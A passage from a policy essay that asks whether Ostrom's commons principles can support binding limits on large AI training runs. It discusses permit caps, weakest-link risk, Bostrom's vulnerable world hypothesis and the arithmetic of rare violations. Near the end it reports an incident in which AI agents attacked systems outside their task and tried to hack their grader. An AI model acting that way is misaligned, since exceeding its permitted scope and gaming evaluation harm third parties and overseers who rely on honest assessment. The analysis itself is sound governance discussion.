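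Atlantic tuna fared worse because the governments that set the limits were also fighting for their own fishing fleets. Scientists disagreed about how the eastern and western stocks were related, and governments often ignored their advice on catches. Japan bought so much of the fish that it nearly had a veto. Epstein, Nenadovic and Boustany (2014) note that the fishery is also an awkward subject for a theory developed from studies of villages, because the fish range across much of the North Atlantic and the Mediterranean.

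The study's negative verdict on tuna is out of date because its coding ended in 2007. The commission later cut quotas and tightened controls, and in 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern", although the western stock was still far below its 1970s level. A weak regime can apparently improve, but this one did so only after several decades of overfishing.

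### Climate policy from many centres

Elinor Ostrom applied the polycentric idea to climate change in *Polycentric Systems for Coping with Collective Action and Global Environmental Change* (2010). She argued that cities, companies, regions and countries could begin on their own and should not wait for a single world treaty, partly because many measures bring local benefits such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Their efforts would also build trust and show which policies worked.

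She did not think this would necessarily be enough. A factory could escape a strict rule by moving somewhere with a weaker one, different governments' policies could conflict, and some participants would cheat or leave the effort to others. An AI developer could similarly escape a strict rule by renting computing power in another country.

The results since then are disappointing overall, though they are hard to judge because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Many cities, companies and countries have adopted climate targets, but global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2010. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

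The European Union's carbon market has a better record than the Paris Agreement. Power stations and factories must hold permits for their emissions, and those with too few pay fines. Emissions from the installations it covers have fallen by about half since 2005. Subsidies for renewable energy and weak industrial output account for part of the decline, but the difference from the Paris Agreement is still consistent with the Rhine case.

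### Coercion without a world state

Hawthorne had to obey because California's courts had power over it, but no court has comparable power over every country. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed American constitution, argued that a confederation has to rely on its member governments to carry out its resolutions, whereas a true government can enforce its laws on individuals. Vincent Ostrom wrote that, by this standard, the United Nations is an organization of states and not a government.

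For problems such as global warming, Mansbridge concludes that people must build institutions to perform the state's four functions at the global level, while preserving the local knowledge and commitment that make smaller systems work. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* warns that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation.

In the large regimes that have worked, governments coerced the companies in their own territory and pressed one another through trade, money and public criticism. Many independent decision-makers can therefore restrain a shared danger without a world government, but in the better-documented successes someone could usually force holdouts to comply.

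A polycentric system for AI computing would leave enforcement largely to the states where the chips and data centres are. Those states could compel a company to comply, as California compelled Hawthorne. If one of them protected its own developers or exempted its own military, only pressure from other states could change that.

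## Whether dangerous AI compute is a common-pool resource

The pumpers of the West Basin all drew on the same groundwater, whereas each AI developer owns or rents its own chips. A company that runs its chips day and night does not slow down anyone else's. Ostrom's principles can help with AI limits only if developers share something other than chips, and it is hard to identify what that is.

### Why chips are private goods

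Compute is clearly rival. While 100,000 chips are training one model, nobody else can use them to train another. Owners can also easily exclude others from using it, since they can lock the building, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. Compute is therefore a private good in the Ostroms' table of goods, like a loaf of bread. Theft and smuggling make exclusion slightly less than perfect, but private goods such as bread can be stolen too.

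The owner of a data centre can easily keep others from using its chips, but an AI limit requires others to stop the owner from using them in certain ways, which is much harder. The cattle owners of Törbel could turn away a member's extra cows because their association controlled the pasture, whereas no association of developers controls anyone's data centre.

Private ownership, Hardin's remedy for the pasture, does not solve the problem here. Chips already have owners, who pay for electricity and worn-out hardware but not for the danger to everyone else. According to Berge and van Laerhoven's *Governing the Commons for two decades* (2011), the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell argues that Hardin's tragedy arises where individually owned things interact with something shared. The herders owned their cows and shared the grass. If chips are like the cows, the shared resource must be something other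 than the chips.

### Pools that widen access

Garrido-Merchán nevertheless calls compute a commons, but the disagreement is mostly about what the word means. He counts an AI institution as a commons if a defined community pools a resource and makes its own rules about access, contributions and benefits. This definition describes how people manage a resource, so it can apply to a private good. Ten farmers who buy a tractor together and agree on a rota have a commons in this sense, even though it is easy to stop someone from using a tractor.

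His taxonomy is a grid with five layers of AI as rows (energy, compute, data, models, and "knowledge and evaluation", which includes shared tests and software) and Ostrom's eight principles as columns. He grades each of the 40 cells on a four-point scale, according to how far existing institutions have developed that function for that layer. His main examples for compute are the National AI Research Resource in the United States, which gives researchers access to publicly funded computing, and EuroHPC, which pools supercomputers across European countries and began opening them to AI training under a 2024 reform. He rates monitoring as strong for compute because compute is easy to measure. But administrators decide who may use the American scheme and how much, so it falls well short of Ostrom's third principle, that users help to make the rules.

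Graduated sanctions are the least developed function in the grid. Garrido-Merchán calls the grades "a map, not a measurement", and they rest on his own reading of the literature, but his examples support the finding. Hospitals that train a shared model can expel a member that sends corrupted updates, but they have few other penalties. Volunteers who maintain free software can do little more than shun a company that profits from it and gives nothing back. Neither group has a penalty comparable to Castellón's small fines.

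These institutions also have nearly the opposite purpose to an AI limit, since they are meant to narrow the gap between the few companies with huge data centres and everyone else. A public supercomputer has to ration its hours, but sharing out 1,000 hours fairly is a different task from agreeing to use only 600. Members of a rationed pool are glad to take any hours that others leave, whereas under a limit somebody has to make sure the spare 400 stay unused. The success of such pools would therefore be weak evidence about whether developers can restrain themselves, and a pool that works well may increase total training.

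Garrido-Merchán also argues that a commons covering only one layer is fragile. For example, a community might pool its chips, but one company might then take control of the resulting model. A cap on AI training has a similar weakness, because people can still copy and run existing models.

### Society's capacity to absorb harm

Society's capacity to absorb harm from AI is a better candidate for the common-pool resource. Dietz and colleagues count the atmosphere into which people release greenhouse gases as a common-pool resource, alongside fisheries and forests. Economists call a resource that absorbs waste a sink. It can take in a certain amount without serious damage, and each user's waste leaves less room for everyone else's.

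Suppose the world's software companies can repair 100 serious security flaws a month before criminals exploit them. Three developers each release a model that helps criminals find a different 40 flaws that month. The companies could keep up with any one of these models, but together the three expose 120 flaws, and 20 go unrepaired. Repair capacity therefore has both properties of a common-pool resource: each release uses up capacity that the others were relying on, and without a law or an agreement nobody can stop a fourth developer from releasing a similar model.

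With only two developers, however, neither would have left the other worse off. *Sustainability and Common-Pool Resources* makes the same point about pastures, which become "unequivocally" common-pool resources only when many herders or many animals use them. Someone who thinks today's AI is far from overwhelming society's defences can accept that the sink exists and still see no need for a limit yet.

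The comparison with the atmosphere fails in two ways. First, a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, but the same number of calculations can produce a harmless translator or a system that helps people make weapons, and nobody has a unit for measuring the danger. Second, AI can enlarge the sink, which burning coal never did for the atmosphere. If each of the three models also helped companies repair 20 more flaws a month, capacity would rise to 160 and all three developers could carry on. Buterin and Naam are in effect hoping for this. The managers of such a sink would have to choose between restricting what goes in and building more capacity, and decentralists would naturally start by building capacity.

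The social scientist Paul Stern calls dangers of this sort common-pool hazards in *Design principles for global commons* (2011). Berge and van Laerhoven explain that such hazards arise when people's use of a technology creates a risk of harm to others who do not use it. An earlier report, *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies* (Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues, 2009), noted that commons research usually deals with things people remove from the environment, while risk research deals with things they add. It warned that commons theory might need changes to fit new technologies, because these create public hazards rather than deplete public goods.

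One such difference is how much warning people get. Fishers who take too much will probably see their catches shrink. Stern and colleagues point out that with a new technology, even the nature of the hazard may be unknowable until it happens.

### The lowest dyke

Many supporters of AI limits fear a single disaster more than a build-up of smaller harms. For them, the shared resource is freedom from catastrophe, which is a public good because one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. Its supply depends on how different developers' efforts combine.

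The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined an island where each citizen owns a slice of the coast and decides how high to build the dyke there. The sea comes in over the lowest section and floods everyone. Protection is therefore a weakest-link good, meaning its level depends on whoever contributes least. The level of an additive good depends on the total contributed, as when factories around a lake fit filters to their waste pipes.

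Suppose there are ten people in each place, and contributing costs 4. Each filter in the lake is worth 1 to each person, so ten are worth 10. Ten sections of dyke are also worth 10 to each person, but nine are worth nothing.

| | All ten contribute | Nine contribute | Nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lake with filters** | 6 each | 5 for each contributor, 9 for the defector | 0 each |
| **Island with dykes** | 6 each | −4 for each contributor, 0 for the defector | 0 each |

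When one person on the lake defects, the other nine lose only 1 each and are still better off than if nobody had fitted a filter. But the defector gains 3, so everyone is tempted to defect. When one person on the island defects, each of the others loses 10, and the defector loses 6. An islander who wants dry land therefore has no reason to hold back if he trusts all the others to build, but if he doubts even one of them, he should save his money.

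Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) gives smallpox eradication as an example of a weakest-link good. As long as the virus circulated in one country, it could return to the rest. Barrett treats mutual restraint, such as not testing nuclear weapons, as a separate category. An AI limit seems to belong in that category too, since it requires developers to refrain from something they would like to do.

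Developers have less reason to cooperate than islanders who each maintain a section of a shared dyke, because a developer may not believe that a catastrophe is likely. Suppose a developer gains 4 by ignoring the limit and loses 10 if it causes a catastrophe. If it puts the chance of causing one at 10%, its expected loss is only 1, so it ignores the limit. Restraint becomes the better choice only if it puts the chance above 40%. The least worried developer will therefore tend to take the fewest precautions, like the islander with the lowest section of dyke.

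It is also uncertain how closely AI resembles the island. Suppose that every developer that ignores the limit has the same chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is then as follows:

| Developers ignoring the limit | If each has a 2% chance | If each has a 50% chance | If each has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 18% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
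| Five | 10% | 97% | almost 100% |
| One | 2% | 50% | 95% |

If each project carries a 2% risk, restraint by nine of the ten developers removes almost nine tenths of the danger, so safety behaves much like the lake. If each carries a 95% risk, the same restraint achieves almost nothing while the tenth developer carries on. People who argue over whether one holdout would ruin an AI limit may be disagreeing about how dangerous a single project is. The table also assumes that the projects' risks are independent. If all the developers use similar methods and their systems share the same fatal flaw, the number of projects matters less than the table suggests.

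For deliberate misuse, the island is the better analogy whatever the odds. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try one AI model after another until one provides it, so good safeguards at nine companies will do little if the tenth has none.

### A commons made by a cap

People can also create a shared resource. If a rule capped the total compute that developers could collectively use for dangerous training, each unit one developer used would leave less for the others. The West Basin pumpers shared a similar limit, the safe level of pumping, though it depended in large part on natural conditions.

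Christoph's World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes such a cap. A regulator would use the amount of compute and other signs of capability to decide which training runs count as high-stakes, and would limit the compute available for them in each period. Developers would need permits, which they could buy and sell. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system. The aim is to make complying cheaper than cheating without watching every run as it happens.

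An annual cap of 2×10<sup>27</sup> operations would allow four training runs the size of Grok 4's. If every developer had safeguards good enough to halve the permits it needed, the same cap would allow eight runs. If every developer needed double the permits, it would allow two. The cap therefore limits compute weighted by estimated risk, and total physical compute can exceed the cap. This weighting makes sense if evaluators can tell safe developers from dangerous ones. If they can't, developers will learn to pass the evaluations, and the limit will loosen without a vote.

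Christoph acknowledges other weaknesses. "Compute is not harm", so permits would have to work alongside other rules, including evaluations of finished models. Developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for instance, a company could present Grok 4's training as six separate runs, each continuing from the last. Governments might also use the monitoring to spy on private companies. Europe's carbon market, the model for the scheme, issued too many permits at first, and their price crashed.

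A decentralist would also object that a single regulator that sets the cap could abuse or abolish it, so the scheme would fail the first test of a decentralist-compatible limit. Christoph suggests that coalitions of countries could recognize one another's audits, but this would divide up the auditing without settling who sets the cap. And because the permits are for sale, the richest companies could buy most of them and do most of the dangerous training that the cap still allows.

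The constructed commons is also a circular answer to the problem of binding restraint. Unlike fish, which exist whether or not anyone governs the fishery, a pool of permitted compute exists only as long as some rule already stops people from training without a permit. Creating the pool therefore can't be what makes that rule binding, though it might help to keep the rule in force. Companies that have paid for permits would have good reason to report a rival that trains without one.

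### Six features of a local commons

Even if developers share a sink or a cap, they may be too unlike villagers for Ostrom's principles to help. Stern identified six features that most of the commons Ostrom studied shared and that global commons generally lack. In a 2021 study quoted in P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, David Rozas and colleagues used Stern's list to assess digital projects such as Wikipedia and found that only some of the usual global difficulties applied. The result for AI compute is similarly mixed, although the entries in the last column are debatable.

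| Feature | Local commons | Climate and other global commons | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A forest or watershed | The planet | Risks are global, but large clusters of chips stand in particular places |
| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions or billions | A handful of leading developers |
| Awareness | Users take from the resource on purpose and live off it | Damage is a by-product that users easily overlook | Risk is a by-product, but leading developers know about it |
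| Interests | Users bear most of the damage themselves | Much of the damage falls on other places and generations | Developers take the profits and share the risk with everyone |
| Culture and institutions | Shared | Very mixed | Engineers have much in common, their governments much less |
| Learning from experience | Good | Limited | Good for small failures, poor for catastrophes |

AI compute's clearest advantage over climate change as a governance problem is that it has few large users. Ten developers could negotiate face to face, whereas billions of people burn fuel. But the advantage may not last, because other companies own much of the world's compute and might be able to join the leaders. Cheaper training methods would allow more companies to do so.

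Developers also know more about what they are doing than most polluters do. Few drivers think about the atmosphere when they start the car, but a company has to plan a large training run months ahead and pay for it. Its managers can hardly use that much compute by accident, even if they misjudge what the model will be able to do.

The comparison is less favourable on users' interests. According to Stern, the largest users of a global commons tend to have strong short-term reasons to keep exploiting it, and global corporations can often avoid the consequences by moving to another country or line of business. An AI company could move some of its training abroad, but it could not escape a worldwide catastrophe. Its interests are therefore closer to everyone else's on the gravest risks than on smaller ones, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, which may do the company very little harm.

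AI developers can learn from one another's failed safeguards. The climate offers less opportunity for this because, as Stern observes, people find it hard to learn from experience elsewhere when there is only one planet. But AI technology keeps changing, so developers have less time to learn than the irrigators of Valencia had, and a catastrophe might leave no one a chance to apply its lessons.

### Which principles carry over

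Stern judged that six of Ostrom's eight principles apply to global resources and technological risks, though often with difficulty. He thought rules suited to ecological conditions were possible. He rejected only the principle of clear boundaries, because nobody can draw a useful boundary around the users of the atmosphere. This principle fits AI compute better than it fits the climate, since people can list large data centres and the companies that use them.

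His revised list, as Berge and van Laerhoven give it, has seven principles. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Invest in science to understand the resource, its users and the people their use affects.
2. Set up independent monitoring that answers to everyone with an interest in the resource.
3. Give those people a meaningful part in choosing the questions scientists study, interpreting the results and making the rules.
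4. Combine scientific analysis with broad public discussion.
5. Have higher-level bodies help lower-level ones to take part.
6. Connect different kinds of institutions, from local to global, in making rules, monitoring and sanctioning.
7. Plan for institutions to adapt and change.

The emphasis on science addresses poor understanding of the resource, which was hardly a problem in Törbel, where anyone could count the cows. Stern argues that when people understand a resource poorly, its users are tempted to act as if the most optimistic forecast were true. He adds that parties with a private interest may control much of the research. Both warnings apply to AI, where developers do much of the research on their own models' dangers.

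The second principle changes Ostrom's advice considerably. In the villages she studied, users could monitor one another because overuse would hurt them all. Stern wants monitors who are independent of the largest users, because those users can best measure their own use but have a reason to under-report it. The third principle also changes her advice, by letting people who are harmed by the use of the resource without gaining from it help make the rules. For AI, that could include almost anyone.

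The fifth principle is less favorable to decentralization. Ostrom asked outside governments to leave users free to make their own rules. Stern thinks this freedom can be counterproductive when companies or local governments can shift the harms of their choices onto others, and that local autonomy may need some restriction. A group of developers that set itself a generous limit would be an example. He still wants higher authorities to delegate power where they can and to provide knowledge and other help.

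Stern and colleagues had been more favourable to decentralised governance in 2009. They wrote that central control is often impossible for technologies that people can use anywhere on Earth, and that it has a poor record. They preferred a mixture of markets, government rules and self-government, partly because several kinds of control are harder to evade than one. They also noted that technology developers may have some informal influence over each other. But they were writing about fields such as genetic engineering and nanotechnology. A large AI data centre is much harder to hide than a laboratory bench, so central control might work better for AI compute than they expected.

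All of this advice has weaker support than Ostrom's original list. She could compare villages that succeeded with villages that failed, but Stern acknowledges that global commons offer few successes to learn from. Stern and colleagues call their own principles working hypotheses.

Stern's advice is least developed on penalties. He thinks graduated sanctions are probably as important for global commons as for local ones, but his list no longer gives them a separate item, and he calls sanctioning people who live under different legal systems a major challenge. He offers one method that needs no authority over the offender, which is to publicize good and bad practice worldwide so that companies protect their reputations with customers and investors. That could matter a good deal to a company that sells AI to the public, but a military laboratory has no such customers to lose.

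## Restraint when a single violation may be enough

Bad publicity comes after an offence, as do fines and expulsion. That was soon enough for Castellón, where guards recorded a water theft about every other day and the canals kept running. For dangerous AI it may be too late. This is probably the strongest objection to using Ostrom's model for AI limits:

1. The institutions Ostrom studied could last because a single offence did limited damage.
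2. They let most first offenders stay and corrected them with small penalties.
3. A single violation of an AI limit could cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.
4. With enough developers and enough years, somebody will commit a first offence.
5. So an AI limit that tolerates first offences is unsafe.

The first two premises describe Ostrom's cases well. The third depends on whether the harm can be reversed, which is different from how large it is. Overfishing can ruin a village, but the fish sometimes come back, and the fishers can write better rules. People could not recover and revise their rules after a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, or after losing control of an AI system they could not switch off.

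*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risks, where disaster comes all at once, from accumulative ones. In its accumulative scenario, mass surveillance, manipulated communication and economic instability build up over years. If most of the danger is of that kind, a limit on AI computing could survive some cheating, as a fishery does. But the objection holds even if only some violations would be fatal.

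### Rare violations over many years

Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of breaking the limit in any year, independently of one another. The chance that all ten comply for a year is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one violation. Over ten years, the chance of at least one violation rises to 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87%, even though average compliance stays at 98%.

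How bad this is depends on how often a violation is fatal. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe within ten years.

| Developers | If every violation is catastrophic | If one in ten is | If one in a hundred is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| Five | 64% | 10% | 1% |
| One | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |

If every violation is catastrophic, keeping the total risk from ten developers to 1% over ten years requires each to have no more than a 0.01% chance of breaking the limit in a year. The commons in Ostrom's book all had much higher violation rates.

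The 87% chance of a violation over ten years depends on developers cheating independently. If they tend to cheat together, violations are concentrated in fewer years. In the extreme case, where each year either all ten cheat or none does, the ten-year chance falls to 18%. But one developer's cheating would probably also make the others more willing to cheat, so the yearly estimate of 2% per developer might be too low.

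The longer a limit lasts, the more likely a violation becomes. According to Axios' *First look*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040. If ten developers each have the same 2% chance of a violation per year, the chance of at least one violation over 14 years is 94%. The delay is meant to give people time to solve the safety problems, but the limit has to hold the whole time.

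### What a developer stands to gain

A self-interested irrigator complies when g ≤ p × (s + v), where g is his gain from cheating, p is the chance of detection, s is the penalty, and v is the value of his future membership. This condition seems much harder to satisfy for an AI developer.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has been boasting of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", meaning the revenue that all sellers might compete for. Suppose one forbidden training run would bring a developer an extra 1% of that, or $300 billion. The developer has a 50% chance of being caught, in which case it would pay a $1 billion penalty for a first offence and lose future membership worth $100 billion. Its expected loss is about $50 billion, so it cheats. The first penalty would have to be $500 billion to deter it, whereas graduated sanctions start small by design.

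A developer that expects its new system to outdo every rival may not value membership at all, because it will not expect to need the benefits membership might give it, such as access to chips and customers or its rivals' restraint. If it also thinks nobody will be able to collect a fine from it, the right-hand side of the condition falls to zero, and even certain detection won't deter it. Like the irrigator who is about to leave the valley, it no longer expects to need the other members, but its violation could also give it control over them.

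This version of the condition assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even when caught. If inspectors can stop a run before it finishes, a developer they catch gains nothing. It also still has rivals, so it still has a membership to lose. It then complies when

(1 − p) × g ≤ p × (s + v)

where p is now the chance that somebody stops the run in time. With the figures above, the developer complies once p reaches about 75%, even though the fine is only $1 billion. For a developer hoping to win outright, then, early interruption matters far more than the size of the first fine.

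A developer may gain more than money by breaking a limit. Buterin argues that an American technology entrepreneur's openly domineering plan and Alexander's careful one are the same in practice, because both require the good side to reach powerful AI before the bad side does. A developer that thinks this way counts saving the world among its gains, and no fine can offset that. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but rejects a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf suspects a financial motive, noting that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's initial public offering. Either motive would make it harder for a developer to comply with a limit.

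### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for strong central control in such cases. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

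Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could try to keep the method secret, but other scientists would rediscover it. It could ban glass, but pieces would lie around for years. In a large population, a few people would use the bomb out of hatred or delusion, or just to see what would happen. The real world avoided this because bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

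He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

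Bostrom's examples differ in how much cheating the world could survive:

| Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | Tolerance for violations |
|---|---|---|
| "Worse global warming" | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Some |
| "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Little, and none if one attack could kill billions |
| "Safe first strike" | A few powerful actors gain from a devastating act | Almost none |
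| "Surprising strangelets" | An experiment has a fatal effect that nobody foresaw | None |

Bostrom thinks that if global warming were worse, the authorities could punish polluters afterwards and let a few go unpunished. But if one release of an engineered disease could kill billions, he thinks even a single state without controls would be unacceptable. Deterrence would not be enough, because some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. No penalty, however large or certain, satisfies the compliance condition for them.

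Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require policing good enough to stop almost any small group before it acts, and global governance that can bind even states with strong reasons to refuse. He illustrates the policing with the "freedom tag" that worries Buterin. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom adds that both capacities would take years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead.

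For large-scale AI training, Bostrom's argument supports something narrower than mass surveillance. He lists AI among the technologies that could give states a reason to strike first, and he doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help much against dangers of that kind. The remedy is an authority that can bind governments. As long as dangerous training requires enormous data centres, his reasoning supports inspecting those sites but not people's homes. If small groups could one day do the same training on cheap equipment, the danger would be more like easy nukes, and the case for mass surveillance would return.

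Bostrom is more cautious than some summaries of his argument suggest. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not say whether the benefits of these powers outweigh their dangers. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure.

### Criticisms of the hypothesis

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that Bostrom is offering one reason among several, but rejects his claim about mass surveillance, partly because surveillance may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Vaccines and protective equipment can limit a pandemic without making people wear cameras, and a government that sees everything may use that power to protect itself rather than the public.

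Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an idea close to Buterin's d/acc, but he doubts this can work alone where attack has a permanent advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that Cold War-style deterrence would not apply in a world with little AI regulation, so people would need a working defence against each offensive technology. A single missing defence could then be enough to allow a catastrophe.

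In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Engineers develop technologies step by step from existing ones, so he thinks researchers could map what is coming, identify the black balls (technologies that would destroy civilization) and leave them undeveloped. He also thinks that heavy-handed control may create the people it is meant to stop, and suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

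A novel can't show how large that fraction is, but the suggestion is plausible enough to count as a drawback of Bostrom's remedy. The map looks less promising for AI. Mowshowitz warned in December 2026 that AI will gain abilities in ways people had not considered, and that anyone who assumes a fixed list of its abilities is reasoning from a bad premise. Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's programme, so even if they succeed, they don't remove the problem of the single violation.

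### A limit well below the danger

A better way to apply Ostrom's model here is to set the limit far below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. A developer would then have to commit several survivable violations before it could commit a fatal one.

Suppose dangerous training starts at 10<sup>28</sup> operations and the limit is 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer cheats by making each run three times the size of the one before, starting from the limit. The first four illegal runs stay below the danger level and the fifth crosses it. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing and stopping each run, the developer completes all five 3% of the time. If the limit were at the danger level, one illegal run would be enough, and the developer would succeed half the time. If each of ten developers has a 2% chance a year of trying, the lower limit cuts the ten-year risk of a dangerous run from 63% to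 6%.

Graduated sanctions make sense again within the margin. The group can treat a first overrun as a mistake, as long as penalties become severe enough to stop the developer well before the fifth run.

These figures make the reply look stronger than it is. If a developer finds a way to hide its first run, it can probably hide the second the same way, so five inspections may be little more likely to catch it than one. A determined developer might also skip the intermediate steps and go straight to a dangerous run.

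The danger level is uncertain as well. Experts can make large errors even in a better-understood field. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons. A safety factor of two above the top of their range would just have covered the error. Experts have no agreed range for the danger level of AI. Buterin describes one school that expects a change on the scale of the industrial revolution and another that thinks AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. If the second school is right, even a limit that looks a hundred times stricter than necessary could fail to prevent disaster.

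The margin will also shrink as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a dangerous system fell by two thirds every year, a hundredfold margin would disappear in just over four years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead an agreement to limit the scale of training. It argues that the agreement would be enough if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could undermine it. The agreement would therefore ban dangerous research as well as large training runs.

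Evidence from 2026 suggests that the margin could shrink quickly. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. His later essay proposes speed limits on this process. A cap on compute alone would not slow AI progress much if the main gains came from better methods.

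Wide margins also have a drawback, because they forbid runs that are probably harmless. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that any intervention should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and cautions that government regulation could backfire. Such narrow targeting is a reasonable way to limit the damage from a mistaken rule, but a rule that forbids little beyond the most dangerous runs leaves little room for a first violation to be survivable.

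### A warning that did little harm

One incident in 2026 gives some support to the idea that small failures come first. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

Developers treated it as a warning. Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting slower progress, and argued that every leading company should act as if it had happened to them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that over a thousand employees of top AI companies called on the US government in July to support international work on pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message after months of security scares and incidents of their own.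 Graduated sanctions are supposed to work in roughly this way, with a failure that does little harm making everyone more careful.

But the agents had not broken any limit on compute, so a cap might not have prevented the incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Valencia's water court could meet every Thursday, but if investigating and punishing each AI offence took three months, a developer could reach its fourth penalty only after a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, while AI might come to resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in a year or two. Developers would therefore have to agree in advance on the whole series of penalties, including the most severe.

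### Few developers, but faster runs

Another reply is that large training runs take time and few organizations can afford them, so violators would be easier to catch than the lone bomb-maker in Bostrom's story.

The number of leading developers is still small. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six American companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is mainly a chip maker, which leaves five model developers. The list omits China's laboratories, and Amodei wrote in November of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, so ten developers is a reasonable guess for the arithmetic. Even with five, if each has a 2% chance of a violation per year, the chance of at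 least one violation in ten years is 64%. Small numbers therefore help mainly by making close inspection practical.

Time is giving less protection than it used to. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about four days at full speed, though a week or two is more realistic because chips rarely run at full speed. A run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations would still take Colossus 2 at least 11 weeks. In the example above, inspectors would have that long to notice a developer that jumped straight to the danger level. They would have less time if the developer could use several data centres at once, or if better methods had already lowered the danger level.

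### When the controller is wrong

Decentralists also reply that central controllers make mistakes. The Castle Bravo test was a government project staffed by some of the best physicists available, but its fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If a single AI authority set the limit too high, every developer it governed could lawfully exceed the safe level. With ten rule-makers, some would probably set a stricter limit.

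The argument for letting many groups set their own rules is strong when people can survive the errors. If ten fisheries have ten different rules and one collapses, the other nine can learn from it. The argument is much weaker where one catastrophe is enough, since nine careful rule-makers can't make up for a careless tenth. A single controller with a 2% chance of a fatal mistake each year has an 18% chance of making at least one within ten years. That is far from safe, but much better than the 87% chance that at least one of ten independent developers, each with the same yearly risk, makes a fatal mistake in that time.

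Decentralization makes a dangerous computing run less likely to go ahead if it adds bodies that can stop one, but more likely if it adds bodies that can permit one on their own. If three reviewers must all approve a run, and each independently passes a dangerous one a tenth of the time, one dangerous run in a thousand gets through. If all three rely on the same mistaken forecast, the rate may be closer to one in ten.

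A controller can also fail without an AI accident, by being captured. Bostrom writes that if a pernicious ideology or special interest captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Decentralists would consider that an irreversible catastrophe too. Suppose the chance of such a capture is 1% a year, on top of the controller's 2% chance of a fatal mistake. The combined risk over ten years is about 26%. The controller is still safer than ten developers if every violation is fatal, but if only one violation in ten is, the developers' risk is 18% and the controller is more dangerous.

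## Monitoring AI compute without a central inspector

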